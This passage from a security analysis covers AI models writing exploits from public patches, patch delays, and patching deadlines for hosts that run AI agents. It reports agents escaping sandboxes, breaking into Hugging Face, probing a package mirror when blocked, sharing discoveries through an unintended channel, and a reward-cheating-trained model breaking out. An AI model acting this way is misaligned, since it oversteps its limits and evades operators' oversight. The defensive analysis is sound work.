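Each Windows exploit therefore cost about $2,000. The closed source code seems to have been less of an obstacle than one might expect. Mythos Preview exploited 38% of the Windows flaws and 44% of the Firefox ones, though the two sets are too different to compare directly.

Microsoft's forecasts did not predict which flaws would be hard for Mythos Preview to exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model produced a crash for 13 of those. It also gained full control through one rated unlikely. A company that postpones patches for flaws with such ratings would have left that flaw open for longer.

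### How the exploits compare with the updates

The fix for the flaw behind the first Firefox exploit had been public for 18 days when Mozilla released Firefox 148. An attacker with Mythos Preview who started when the fix appeared would have had a working exploit for the engine for almost all of that time.

There are no reports of anyone doing this at the time. The researchers used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days, and combined the model's working time with the dates when Mozilla published the fix and the release. The calculation is fair because the model received only material that was public on the first day, but it assumes that an attacker would notice the right change at once.

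Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly releases of small updates, which shortens the period of danger a good deal but doesn't eliminate it. If the slowest of the eight exploits takes 12 hours, a weekly release still comes too late for most fixes, unless Mozilla publishes them on the last day before the release.

For Windows, the researchers compared their times with the schedule of Windows Autopatch, which forces a restart only on day 11. They conclude that all eight exploits would have existed before any device had received the patch. That may be slightly too strong, since some organisations update their first devices within hours. But a machine that restarts on day 11 would have run the vulnerable kernel for ten days after the last exploit was ready. Even CISA's three-day limit for the most urgent flaws is four times as long as the 18 hours.

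### Safeguards and downloadable models

Anthropic ran these tests with its safeguards switched off, and Wang and colleagues used special access programmes that also switch safeguards off. Ordinary customers get a more restricted model. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's normal safety filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt, 88% of them before the model had run a command.

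This is encouraging, but the researchers used their standard instructions, did not try to disguise the task, and asked for an exploit from the start. The experiment did not cover an agent that turns to a flaw in the middle of an ordinary job, which might look quite different to a filter.

By October 2026, attackers no longer needed a company's permission to use a model that could write working exploits. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM 5.3 in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*. GLM 5.3 is a Chinese model that anyone can download and run on their own computer, where nobody else can impose a filter on it. Using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, GLM 5.3 compromised six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 of computing.

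This test removed another limit of Anthropic's study. Xiao and colleagues had attacked the JavaScript engine on its own, without the further protections of a complete browser. Ament and colleagues, who published their work with the research group Epoch AI, attacked the browser itself. A user could have lost any file on the computer, along with saved passwords, just by opening a web page.

In the spring tests by Wang and colleagues, an earlier version of the same model, GLM-5.1, exploited four of 898 flaws. The tasks differ, so the two results cannot give a rate of improvement. But an operator who was reassured in May by the weakness of downloadable models no longer had reason to be about five months later.

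Anthropic also has an interest in how people judge its models, since it sells them and advises others on the danger, but outsiders have confirmed the main point. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself for the ExploitBench ranking, then gave the full transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. Epoch AI combined several security benchmarks into one index and found a big jump with Mythos Preview.

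### The choice of flaws

All of these studies used selected flaws. Pu and colleagues took only flaws that people had already exploited. The Windows study took only flaws that raise a user's privileges, because the grader can easily check whether an exploit has worked, so its result does not show that a model can exploit 38% of all Windows kernel flaws. In *SoK*, a review from the US standards institute NIST and two universities, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) note that benchmarks in this field generally rely on such curated targets.

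The selection of flaws can also lower scores, because some of the flaws in ExploitGym may be impossible to exploit. In that case, even a perfect attacker would score below 100%.

An agent needs to exploit only one flaw, so even a low success rate per flaw can put a host at serious risk. Suppose a host has 20 unpatched kernel flaws and the agent has a 4% chance of exploiting each, which was roughly GPT-5.5's rate in ExploitGym with the protections on. If the chances are independent, the agent has a 56% chance of exploiting at least one. The rate for an ordinary kernel flaw is probably much lower than 4%, since the benchmark concentrates on severe flaws, but a host that runs an old kernel for months can miss hundreds of fixes.

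### Laboratory conditions

The models had an exact copy of the vulnerable software, could crash it as often as they liked, and faced no defenders. On a working sandbox host, a single failed attempt might crash the kernel and alert the operator. An attacker can practise on a copy elsewhere, but first has to find out the exact kernel version and build the copy.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a real campaign also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. Their test covers only the step that used to require the rarest skills, so it is good evidence that a shortage of experts no longer protects unpatched machines, but weaker evidence of how many break-ins will follow.

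Wang and colleagues also limited the models by giving each model only one attempt per flaw and no specialist tools. An attacker can try again and use several models. The models succeeded on partly different flaws, so all the runs together solved 239, while the best single model solved 157 in its two hours.

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the model to attack. The results measure what a model can do when asked, but not how often an agent would try to attack while repairing a program or tidying a database.

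### Answers in the training data

The kernel flaws in Anthropic's April test dated from 2024 and 2025, so there is reasonable doubt about whether Mythos Preview worked out its exploits itself. It may have read about the flaws during training, or even seen published exploits for them, and remembered the answers. Carlini and colleagues accept that this is conceivable, but reply that the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws.

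Two of the studies deal with the problem more directly. Pu and colleagues compared flaws patched before and after the model's training data ended. The agent crashed the kernel for 59% of the older flaws and 52% of the newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few cases. All 21 flaws in the Windows test became public after the training data of every tested model had ended, so the eight exploits in that test could not have come from memory.

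Whether an agent worked out an exploit or remembered it matters less for patching than for measuring intelligence. If a host still has an unpatched flaw from 2024, the operator is at risk either way. A better memory makes a model more dangerous when the flaw is old.

### Public records and new kernel fixes

Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack in a decade of public data, which included more than 300,000 CVE records. That time should be getting shorter if exploits have become this quick and cheap to produce. The number of disclosed flaws did change, more than doubling in 2026.

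This is the best evidence that the experiments don't describe current attacks. Criminals may have lacked access to capable models, since the strongest was restricted for much of the year and a comparable downloadable one appeared only in August. They may also have had more old flaws than they could use, so a faster supply of exploits made little difference to them. The finding gives operators a reason not to panic about every internet-facing server, but like other records of attacks from outside, it has little relevance to a sandbox with a capable agent inside.

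The supply of fixes for such an agent to study is also growing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that one run of its automated system had found and validated 948 flaws that let a program already on a Linux machine gain higher privileges. The run cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw, and the system also wrote patches. The flaws were new when OpenAI found them, but each becomes an n-day when the kernel developers publish its fix.

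## How long fixes take to reach machines

An exploit that appears within hours of a fix endangers only the machines that still lack the fix. Published medians for how long machines go unpatched range from nine to 87 days. All of them cover flaws in CISA's KEV catalog, the ones organisations have most reason to fix quickly.

### Nine, 43 or 87 days

The usual figures come from Verizon's annual breach report. The 2026 edition covers more than 13,000 organisations. They fully fixed only 26% of their KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the median number of KEV flaws that an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

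Organisations had partly fixed a further 58%, according to CPO Magazine. This most likely means that they had patched some of the affected machines. They had left the remaining 16% entirely unfixed, up from 12% a year earlier, according to Edgescan's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

The 43-day median almost certainly excludes flaws that were not fully fixed. Fewer than half of the flaws were fully fixed, so a median that included the rest would be undefined. The typical KEV flaw therefore stayed open on at least one machine for longer than 43 days, or was still open when Verizon stopped counting.

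Moody's, a credit rating agency, reports the slowest patching. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes an October study that found a median of 87 days. The data date from February, and Moody's had already published the same figure in April in *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026), which explains the method. Bitsight, a company affiliated with Moody's, scans the internet for flaws at about 9,500 organisations that Moody's rates. The count runs from when a scan first detects a flaw until scans no longer detect it. Unfixed flaws stay in the sample as open and raise the median.

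Poireault counts the 87 days from disclosure, but Bitsight usually takes days or weeks to start detecting a new flaw, so the time from disclosure must be longer than 87 days. If an organisation puts an unpatched server behind a firewall, the flaw also disappears from the scans, and Moody's then treats the flaw as closed.

The shortest median comes from Qualys, which supplied data to Verizon. Its report *The Broken Physics of Remediation* draws on scans of more than 10,000 organisations and counts each flaw on each machine separately. When organisations fixed a KEV flaw on a machine in 2025, they took a median of nine days from detection.

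| Source | What it times | Start of the count | Flaws never fixed | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys | One flaw on one machine | First detection | Left out | 9 days |
| Verizon | One flaw across an organisation | Detection | Apparently left out | 43 days |
| Moody's | A flaw visible from the internet | First detection from outside | Counted as open | 87 days |

Suppose a company finds a flaw on ten machines. It patches nine of them after 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 14, 20 and 43 days and forgets the tenth. The median for those nine is nine days, but the company-wide fix is incomplete and so has no completion time. If the company had only the nine patched machines, the full fix would have taken 43 days. If the forgotten machine is also the only one that faces the internet, an outside scanner will keep detecting the flaw.

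An operator who runs agents on all ten machines should worry about the last one to be patched. Moody's found no clear link between a sector's average patching speed and its number of breaches, but sectors with more old, unfixed flaws did have more breaches. This is only a correlation between sectors, but Moody's explanation is plausible: an attacker needs only one weak machine, and an average doesn't show it.

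Qualys found that 35% of KEV flaws were still open on machines 28 days after CISA listed them, 21% after 91 days and 9% after 364 days. The share fell by only 0.7 percentage points between day 280 and day 364. Qualys blames old systems, unclear ownership and limits on when staff may change a machine.

Another kind of statistic, the age of flaws that are still open, makes patching look slower than it is. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that 86% to 97% of the open critical and high-risk flaws at 1,293 firms had been open for more than 90 days. A firm can have a figure this high even if it fixes most flaws much sooner. If it finds ten flaws a month, fixes nine within a week and never fixes the tenth, it will have 24 open flaws after two years, and 21 of them, or 88%, will be more than three months old.

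These medians all fit a sandbox host poorly, because outside scans rarely detect the kernel flaws that matter most there, and many such flaws never enter the KEV catalog. For flaws outside the catalog, Moody's median was 107 days.

### From the source code to the running kernel

All three counts start when a scanner detects a flaw on a machine, so they leave out any delay before the scanner can recognize the flaw. For open-source software, that delay can be long.

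Someone first has to recognise that a change to the code is a security fix. *Aftershock* (2026) examined how Linux kernel fixes reach Android phones, whose makers maintain their own versions of the kernel. In some cases, makers shipped four or five firmware releases without fixes that were already public. The paper's tentative explanation is that a change that nothing marks as urgent waits until the maker adopts a batch of newer kernel code. Server distributions have different routines, but their maintainers also have to pick the urgent fixes out of a very large number.

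Even after a fix is recognised, its urgency can be unclear. In October 2026 the Linux kernel developers announced CVE-2026-98432, a flaw in the kernel's network code, and scored it 9.8 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) shows that Red Hat's page for the flaw gave it 5.9, while a data file from the same company gave it 8.1. The 14-day limit in Britain's Cyber Essentials applies to flaws scored 7 or more, so whether a company faced that deadline could depend on which of Red Hat's two scores it read.

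Developers then have to backport the fix, which means applying it to older versions of the software. The old code may differ from the new, so they sometimes have to rewrite the fix and test it again. Pu and colleagues cite earlier research in which kernel fixes often took dozens of days to reach the versions that people use, and sometimes more than half a year because someone had overlooked them. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) found that fixes were slower on older kernel branches, although a branch's age explained only a small part of the difference.

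Backporting can be much slower where it is nobody's job. *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) examined the scripts that open-source projects use to build and test their code. Fixes that developers had apparently backported on purpose took a median of 243 days to reach an older release branch, and only about 7% arrived within a week. Kernel developers are far better organised, but a sandbox also depends on smaller projects, such as a proxy or a package mirror, whose maintainers may support old versions only when they have time.

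Next, the distribution builds a package and tests it. The time this takes can vary widely between distributions, even for the same small fix. The fix for the October flaw was reportedly two lines long. By 29 October, Debian, SUSE, Oracle and Amazon had shipped repaired kernels for at least some of their versions, but Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux had shipped none, according to The Hacker News. Sneddon (2026), in *Ubuntu users slam Canonical over late Linux TCP bug fix*, reports that Ubuntu's kernels were still in testing on 3 November. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, says it tests kernels on thousands of certified machines before a release. It had recently introduced a schedule meant to deliver kernel fixes faster, but the fixed testing period in that schedule appears to have caused the delay.

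Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-98432* gives 15 October as the publication date. It lists fixed kernels for version 22.04 and later within 26 days, by 10 November, when versions 16.04, 18.04 and 20.04 were still vulnerable. On 30 November, two weeks after another kernel flaw became public, Debian had fixed kernels but Ubuntu listed every release as vulnerable, according to KBY Technologies' *NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*.

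Once a package is available, a careful organisation installs it on a few machines, waits to see whether problems appear, and then installs it on the rest. This is why Windows Autopatch takes about a week to offer an update to most of an organisation's devices.

The last step is restarting the machine. Installing a kernel package puts new files on the disk, but the machine keeps running the old kernel from memory until it restarts. Live patching can replace parts of a running kernel, but it does not cover every flaw. A host that installs the package on 9 April and restarts on 4 May remains open to attack between those dates, even if the patching records give 9 April as the date of the fix.

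### Up to date and still vulnerable

On the morning of 3 November, the owner of an Ubuntu 24.04 server could have installed every standard update and still had a vulnerable kernel. An updater compares the packages on a machine with those the distribution offers. If the distribution has not released a fix, the updater finds nothing to install, and a dashboard that relies on it shows the host as fully patched.

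This happens most easily with a long-support distribution, which keeps the same main version of each program for years so that customers' software continues to work. Its developers add selected fixes to the old code. This avoids many unwelcome changes, but a fix arrives only if somebody selects it. *Aftershock* found that phones with continued support and regular kernel updates could still miss a particular security fix, and the same reasoning applies to any kernel whose maintainers choose fixes one by one.

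Vulnerability scanners catch some of these cases. During the October delay, a scanner that read Ubuntu's data could report the flaw because the flaw had a CVE number and Ubuntu listed its kernels as vulnerable. Scanners usually look up each CVE in the distribution's records rather than compare version numbers with the original project's, since a distribution may have added the fix to an older version.

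If a fix has no CVE number, like those rclone now releases, a scan that looks up CVE entries can't show that the fix is missing. An operator can manually cover the most important programs, the few that form the sandbox boundary, by following their release notes and checking which fixes the distribution has included.

A scanner that reads only the list of installed packages will count a new kernel as soon as it is on the disk, even if the machine has not restarted and is still running the old one. Operators should therefore record the version that is running. They should do the same for container runtimes and proxies, which may continue to run old code until someone restarts them.

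### Reasons for patching slowly

Chainguard surveyed 1,300 security leaders, and The IT Nerd (2026) reported the results in *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched*. Among leaders at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 66% admitted that they sometimes knowingly left serious flaws unpatched, compared with 27% at companies below $250 million. Larger companies cited disruption to their operations (48%) and competing revenue priorities (46%), while smaller ones cited difficulty testing patches (59%). Chainguard sells software images that it keeps patched, so it benefits from such answers, but the reasons are believable.

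An update can do more damage than the attack it is meant to prevent. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike had sent it to all its customers at once, without trying it on a few machines first. The update contained new detection data rather than a patch for a flaw, but a patch released the same way could cause similar damage.

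Restarting a database server in the middle of the day also interrupts everyone who uses it, so many organisations allow restarts only at fixed times, perhaps one night a month. A team that misses one of these times may have to wait for the next.

The strongest argument concerns volume. In Qualys data, the number of KEV flaws on individual machines grew from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025, while the number of organisations grew only modestly. The median time for a completed fix stayed at nine days between 2024 and 2025, but the share of flaws still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attributes this rise to the growing number of flaws waiting to be fixed, not to slower patching.

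In each of the four years, organisations fixed only about 40% of these flaws within a week of detection. In a passage quoted in runZero's *Beyond bugs*, Verizon suggests that this may be a "speed of light" for patching. Alex Pinto, the study's lead author, says in IT Brew's *By the numbers*, "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible." He wants organisations to put more effort into limiting what attackers can reach.

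The comparison with physics goes too far, because the limit comes from approvals, tests and maintenance nights, which organisations can change. Qualys also sells the automation it recommends. But the pressure is real and probably worse now. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. In 2026 Microsoft broke its own record for the number of security updates in three consecutive monthly releases, according to Poireault.

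### Waiting before installing new versions

A new release can contain malicious code. In September 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several very popular JavaScript packages, and others noticed and removed them within hours. Anyone who installed the newest version in that time got the attackers' code, but people who updated a day later avoided it.

Some developers therefore advise waiting a few days, often a week, before installing a new version of a package. Package managers such as pnpm have added a setting that ignores versions younger than a chosen age. Waiting helps even if everyone does it, because security companies scan new releases automatically and don't rely on victims to report attacks.

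A week is not always enough time to discover a malicious release. In 2024 someone who had won the trust of the maintainer of xz, a widely used compression tool, hid a back door in two releases. A developer discovered it by chance about five weeks after the first release. Debian's stable version and the main long-support distributions had not yet adopted either release, so the slow adoption that delays their security fixes protected their users in this case.

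A one-week wait on every release also delays security fixes by a week. Exempting security releases would avoid that delay, but it relies on someone labeling each release correctly, and attackers can describe a malicious version as an urgent fix.

It makes sense to patch two groups of sandbox software on different schedules. The packages an agent installs for its work come from many small projects, and a flaw in one usually doesn't weaken the sandbox's boundary, so a package mirror can hold back new versions for a week with little added risk. The kernel, the hypervisor, the container runtime and the mirror's own software are the boundary, and delaying their fixes for a week leaves a known way out open. An operator normally gets most of this software from a distribution, which signs its packages and has people who review changes. These checks don't rule out another case like xz, but they make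 one much less likely than a stolen password at a small project.

### Hosts that an operator can replace

Most objections to fast patching are weaker for a sandbox host. It does one job and runs few programs, so there is less to test. If the sandboxes are temporary and results are stored elsewhere, nothing on the host needs to be kept. The operator can build a new image (a complete copy of the host's software) with the fixed kernel, start new hosts from it and delete the old ones. If the new kernel fails, the operator can return to the old image within minutes, but this also brings back the flaw.

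For example, an operator with 100 such hosts, on which no task lasts longer than four hours, could update them ten at a time. The operator stops sending new tasks to ten hosts, lets the current ones finish, replaces the hosts and moves on to the next ten. All 100 have the fix after about 40 hours, not counting a few minutes for each replacement, without losing any tasks. This pace also gives the operator time to notice a bad update before it reaches the whole fleet.

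For the invented kernel flaw from the first section, this operator would have finished on 11 April instead of 4 May and cut the patch gap from 40 days to 17. Replacing hosts faster would not shorten the 15 days before the package appeared.

An operator who can tolerate a failed host has more options in that earlier period. Sneddon reports that in November Canonical told Ubuntu users they could install the kernels still in testing. This is risky on a database server, but it is reasonable to install them on a few replaceable hosts first and then on the rest. Building the kernel developers' stable release would have fixed the invented hosts by about 4 April, but only a fairly large team can keep building and testing its own kernels.

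The plan depends heavily on short tasks. If an agent works for three days at a time, ten rounds of waiting take 30 days, which is as long as the usual deadline. The alternatives are to interrupt the agents or to save their work and resume it on a new host. Saving files is easy, but a half-finished job may also include running programs and open connections that are lost in the move.

Many operators add hosts automatically when demand rises, and every new host starts from the image. If the operator patches the running hosts but forgets the image, new hosts will run the old kernel. Hosts with graphics processors are harder to replace quickly, because their drivers often have to match the kernel version. A system that can put a fix on every host in two days can also spread a malicious release just as fast.

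Operators who rent their sandboxes depend on how quickly the provider patches. Zorz (2026) reports in *EU cyber scores look healthy* that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that 45% of the IT service providers it surveyed took more than three months to patch critical systems. The survey was not specifically about sandbox providers, and the large cloud companies are probably much faster. Even so, the finding is a good reason to ask for a patching deadline in the contract, and to ask whether it runs from the release of the public fix or of the distribution's package.

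Replacement works worst on developers' laptops, where many coding agents run, because developers have work open and decide for themselves when to restart. Qualys lists remote laptops among the machines that take longest to patch. A company can patch its servers within two days and still have agents running for weeks on laptops that need a restart.

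## What changes when the attacker is already inside

Sandbox hosts often can't be reached from the internet, so the usual reasoning is that a kernel fix can wait some weeks while staff deal with the public web servers. Waiting relies on four protections: an attacker must first reach the machine, attacks elsewhere will give some warning, a working exploit takes rare skill or a lot of money, and an attacker needs a motive. A capable agent inside the sandbox makes the first three much weaker. Most agents have no reason to attack anything, however, and people who disagree about how urgently to patch a sandbox mostly disagree about how far to rely on that lack of motive.

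### Reach

An outside attacker who wants to use a kernel flaw usually has to get a program running on the machine first, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw in a website. These attempts can fail, and a firewall may block them entirely. An agent already runs programs on the machine as part of its job. It also constantly interacts with the software meant to contain it, which is the host's kernel for a container and mainly the hypervisor and simulated devices for a virtual machine.

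An attacker's starting point can matter more than its ability. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview exploited Linux kernel flaws from a program already on the machine but never across a network, although it tried different flaws in the two cases.

Some flaws are out of an agent's reach too. No one can exploit a flaw in the driver for a device the host does not have, and a carefully configured container blocks access to many kernel functions. But a firewall between the host and the internet does not stop an agent from exploiting a kernel flaw it can already reach.

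### Warning

CISA's shorter deadlines for flaws in the KEV catalog depend on reports of attacks elsewhere. An agent that works out an exploit on its own host gives no such warning. Its attack may be the first to use the flaw, and if the operator misses it, probably nobody else will see it.

Operators can also mistake an attack for harmless odd behavior by the agent. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI received an alert about agents in one of its security tests, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. In the more serious incident that followed, agents began using an unknown flaw on 8 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced a break-in that turned out to be the work of the same agents. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. A deadline that started with news of an attack would have started eight days after the agents began using the flaw.

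Unlike the victim of an outside attack, the operator can record every command the agent gives, often read the model's written reasoning, and switch the agent off. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Such an alert is a good reason to stop an agent, but it comes after the attempt has begun, so monitoring is not a good substitute for patching the flaw.

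### Skill, money and time

Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. A criminal has to weigh that against the likely gain, and many flaws are not worth exploiting. When the attacker is an agent inside the sandbox, the operator pays for the computing and the model's skill comes with the service, so the agent can develop an exploit without anyone deciding that it is worth the cost.

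Time limits the agent more than money does. Anthropic's slowest Windows exploit took 18 hours, and an agent with 20 minutes to repair a program is unlikely to finish one like it. Anthropic reports that in four incidents where Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. OpenAI found that the longer its models could work on a task, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox. An operator who lets agents work for days therefore takes a larger risk with the same unpatched kernel than one who runs short tasks.

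Short tasks offer less protection when an exploit is already public, because the agent has to find or remember it rather than develop it.

### Motive

Unlike an outside attacker, who intends to attack from the start, an agent has usually been given some other task. It has no reason to attack the host's kernel unless something stops it from finishing that task.

The clearest evidence about what prompts agents to misbehave comes from tasks they could not complete. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through a channel OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI counts impossible tasks among the main causes of the July incident. Anthropic likewise advises people who test its models to confirm that every task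 has a solution, because agents that cannot finish a task often look for workarounds.

Ordinary work often includes tasks that an agent cannot finish as instructed, such as one that needs a file on a server it may not contact. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to fill in a spreadsheet, could not reach the linked files, and tried without success to break through the package mirror. The agent had none of the safeguards that customers' agents have, but nobody had asked it to attack anything.

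A model's training also affects how it reacts to an obstacle. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 sets of tasks in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox, while the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. An operator cannot inspect a model's training, and a new version may behave differently from the old one.

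The motive can also come from a person. An outsider may hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads, or a customer who rents a sandbox may tell the agent to escape from it. In both cases, the attacker has ordinary human motives and can act through an agent already running on the machine.

### A host-kernel flaw under BOD 26-04

Suppose a US agency runs coding agents in containers on a server inside its network. The kernel developers announce a flaw that lets any program on the machine take full control of it. The agency answers the four questions in BOD 26-04 to find the deadline for patching the flaw.

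The server is not publicly exposed, because nobody on the internet can reach it. The flaw is new, so it is not in the KEV catalog. Exploiting it gives an attacker total control. It is less clear whether an attacker can automate the exploitation. The definition of automation includes finding the target and delivering the attack, so a flaw that needs a program already on the machine probably doesn't qualify.

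With these answers, the agency can leave the fix until the server's next scheduled upgrade. If the agency decides that exploitation can be automated, it has 60 days to apply the fix.

The table gives the deadlines for a flaw that allows total control, depending on how the agency answers the question about exposure:

| Host-kernel flaw | Host not exposed | Host exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not automatable | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
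| Not in KEV, automatable | 60 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not automatable | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| In KEV, automatable | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days and forensic triage |

Answering "not exposed" lengthens the deadline considerably, even though the agent can send requests to the flawed kernel all day. The exception is a listed flaw whose exploitation can be automated.

The agency could argue that the agent is an untrusted party. That makes sense for security, but it stretches CERT/CC's definition of exposure, because the agency put the agent on the server and the agent does not reach it over a public network. A company that rents sandboxes to anyone who signs up fits the definition better, since untrusted customers reach its hosts over the internet.

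CISA's own listings follow the same order of urgency. On 26 August 2026 it added a Linux kernel flaw from 2022 to the catalog and gave agencies two weeks to fix it. The same day, it gave them three days to fix a flaw in Citrix's NetScaler. ComplianceHub explains that an attacker needs a foothold to use the kernel flaw, which then gives them full control. CISA's order is right for most servers, but an agent already has a foothold on the host it runs on, so the kernel flaw is more urgent there.

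Agencies also have a strong incentive to take machines off the internet. According to Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders*, doing so can move 76.7% of a machine's flaws to longer deadlines, and Tenable considers it the most effective single step towards compliance. It reduces the danger from outside attackers, but an AI agent already inside can still reach any flaws it could reach before. If the agency uses the extra time and patches later, the agent has longer to exploit them.

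Securin, a security company, also objects that the directive assesses one flaw at a time, while attackers combine them. Two flaws whose patches can each wait may together let an attacker into a system or, in this case, let the agent out of the sandbox. A capable agent with hours to work can look for such combinations.

An agency can still patch sooner, since the directive only sets the latest permitted date. If it wants its deadlines to reflect the danger from agents, it could answer "exposed" for every machine that runs them, and would then have three or 14 days to patch a kernel flaw of this kind.

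### The chance of at least one success

Operators who run many agents need to consider all the runs together. Let p be the chance that a single run exploits the flaw successfully, and n the number of runs that take place while the flaw is open and an exploit is feasible. The chance that one run does not succeed is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

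1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an exploit becomes feasible one day after the fix is public, the operator runs 10,000 tasks a day, and p is one in a million. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has published a measured value of p for kernel flaws in ordinary work. An operator who uses all of a three-day deadline has two dangerous days, or 20,000 runs, and about a 2% chance of at least one success. A 30-day deadline leaves 29 dangerous days, or 290,000 runs, and raises the chance to 25%. A 90-day deadline leaves 890,000 runs and raises it to 59%.

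The result depends heavily on p:

| Chance per run | 3 days | 14 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 73% | 94% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2% | 12% | 25% | 45% | 59% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Even a 90-day deadline looks tolerable for this flaw if p is one in 100 million, but a three-day deadline is uncomfortable if p is one in 100,000. To keep the risk under 1%, p would have to be below about one in 89 million with a 90-day deadline, or one in two million with a three-day deadline.

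The probability p is the chance that an agent attempts an attack multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. A p of one in a million could mean that agents make an attempt in one run in 10,000 and that one attempt in 100 succeeds. A more capable model raises the chance of success, while safeguards mostly reduce how often agents try.

The number of runs matters as much as the number of days, but the usual patch deadlines are the same however many runs an operator has. If the chance of an attack is one in a million per run, the risk over 30 days is about 0.3% for a small company with 100 runs a day and about 25% for an operator with 10,000.

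The calculation also understates the risk of deadlines that start when the distribution releases its package. For the invented kernel flaw in the first section, the package came 15 days after the public fix. A three-day deadline from the package therefore leaves 17 dangerous days instead of two, and the chance of a success at one in a million rises from 2% to 16%.

Ordinary testing will not determine p. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, an operator would need about three million independent runs without a success, which would take 300 days at 10,000 runs a day. By then the operator would probably have changed both the model and the kernel.

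### Why copies of a model are not independent

The formula treats runs as independent, but copies of one model share the same training and often the same instructions. If one copy can exploit a certain flaw, the others probably can too. If it can't, another 10,000 runs may add very little risk.

Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the model can exploit this flaw, but if it can, each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. The average chance per run is still one in a million. The chance of at least one success is about 0.9% with a three-day deadline and 1% with a 90-day deadline, far below the 59% in the table. In this example, a shorter deadline hardly lowers the chance of a first success, because a model that can exploit the flaw will probably do so within days. But it does limit the number of successes, which for a model that can exploit the flaw would average about two in the first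 three days and 89 over the full 90.

Runs can also affect one another. OpenAI found that agents working on separate tasks had shared what they discovered, so a success in one run made success in later runs more likely. When that happens, the last weeks of a long deadline are more dangerous than the first. In Anthropic's four incidents each copy worked alone, but an operator who gives agents a common place to store files should expect that they could share discoveries.

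The table is therefore more useful for comparing deadlines and fleets than for predicting a break-in. Operators can make the independence assumption more realistic by giving each run a fresh sandbox with nothing left over from earlier runs.

### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models in a security test escaped their sandbox through previously unknown flaws and broke into Hugging Face's systems. No patch deadline applied, because there was no fix to install. OpenAI had quickly blocked an earlier flaw in the same supporting software, on 5 and 6 July, and reported it to the maker. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were using a different flaw.

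That is strong evidence that fixing one flaw at a time cannot contain a determined agent for long. It is weaker evidence about ordinary agents, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards to test how well the models could attack, and many copies worked for a long time on tasks, some of which were impossible.

The other case is an experiment from August, in which an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits told an OpenAI model to escape from a virtual machine. The model succeeded even though the engineer had installed every update the distribution offered. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* gives enough detail to compare how far the fixes for the flaws involved had progressed.

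At the start, the host lacked a fix for a kernel flaw that had been public for a few weeks, and the agent crashed the machine while trying to exploit it. The engineer could have removed that flaw by updating. After the update, the agent used flaws that the original developers had already fixed but the distribution had not. One of them had no CVE number. The engineer then built the newest version of the virtual machine software from source, after which the agent needed several previously unknown flaws and a kernel flaw that the developers had fixed without anyone recognising it as a security problem.

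Each improvement in patching removed vulnerabilities the agent had been using and made escape harder, but none kept it in the sandbox. Both findings matter, though people tend to quote only the one that suits them.

The test covered one engineer's computer, which ran an older version of Debian with some of the processor's protections switched off. The model was made for security work, was clearly ordered to escape, and had about 12 hours for its longest attempt. The engineer had to restart the machine by hand whenever it froze, which the staff of a well-run service would notice. The case is good evidence of what a capable agent can do against an ordinary virtual machine, but it provides no evidence of how often one would try.

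### Patching the boundary at once

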